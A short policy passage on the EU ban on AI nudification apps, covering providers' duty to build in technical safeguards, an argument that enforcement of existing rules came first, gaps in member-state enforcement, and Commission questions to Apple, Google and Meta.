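The EU ban puts the duty on the company that supplies the system. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making such images. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. This objection is strong for Grok on X, because the duty to assess risks already existed. The new ban is more useful for the separate app and for the many small nudification services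 that are not part of any large platform.

A week before the EU ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission is also asking Apple, Google and Meta, which distribute nudification apps, how they keep the apps from spreading.
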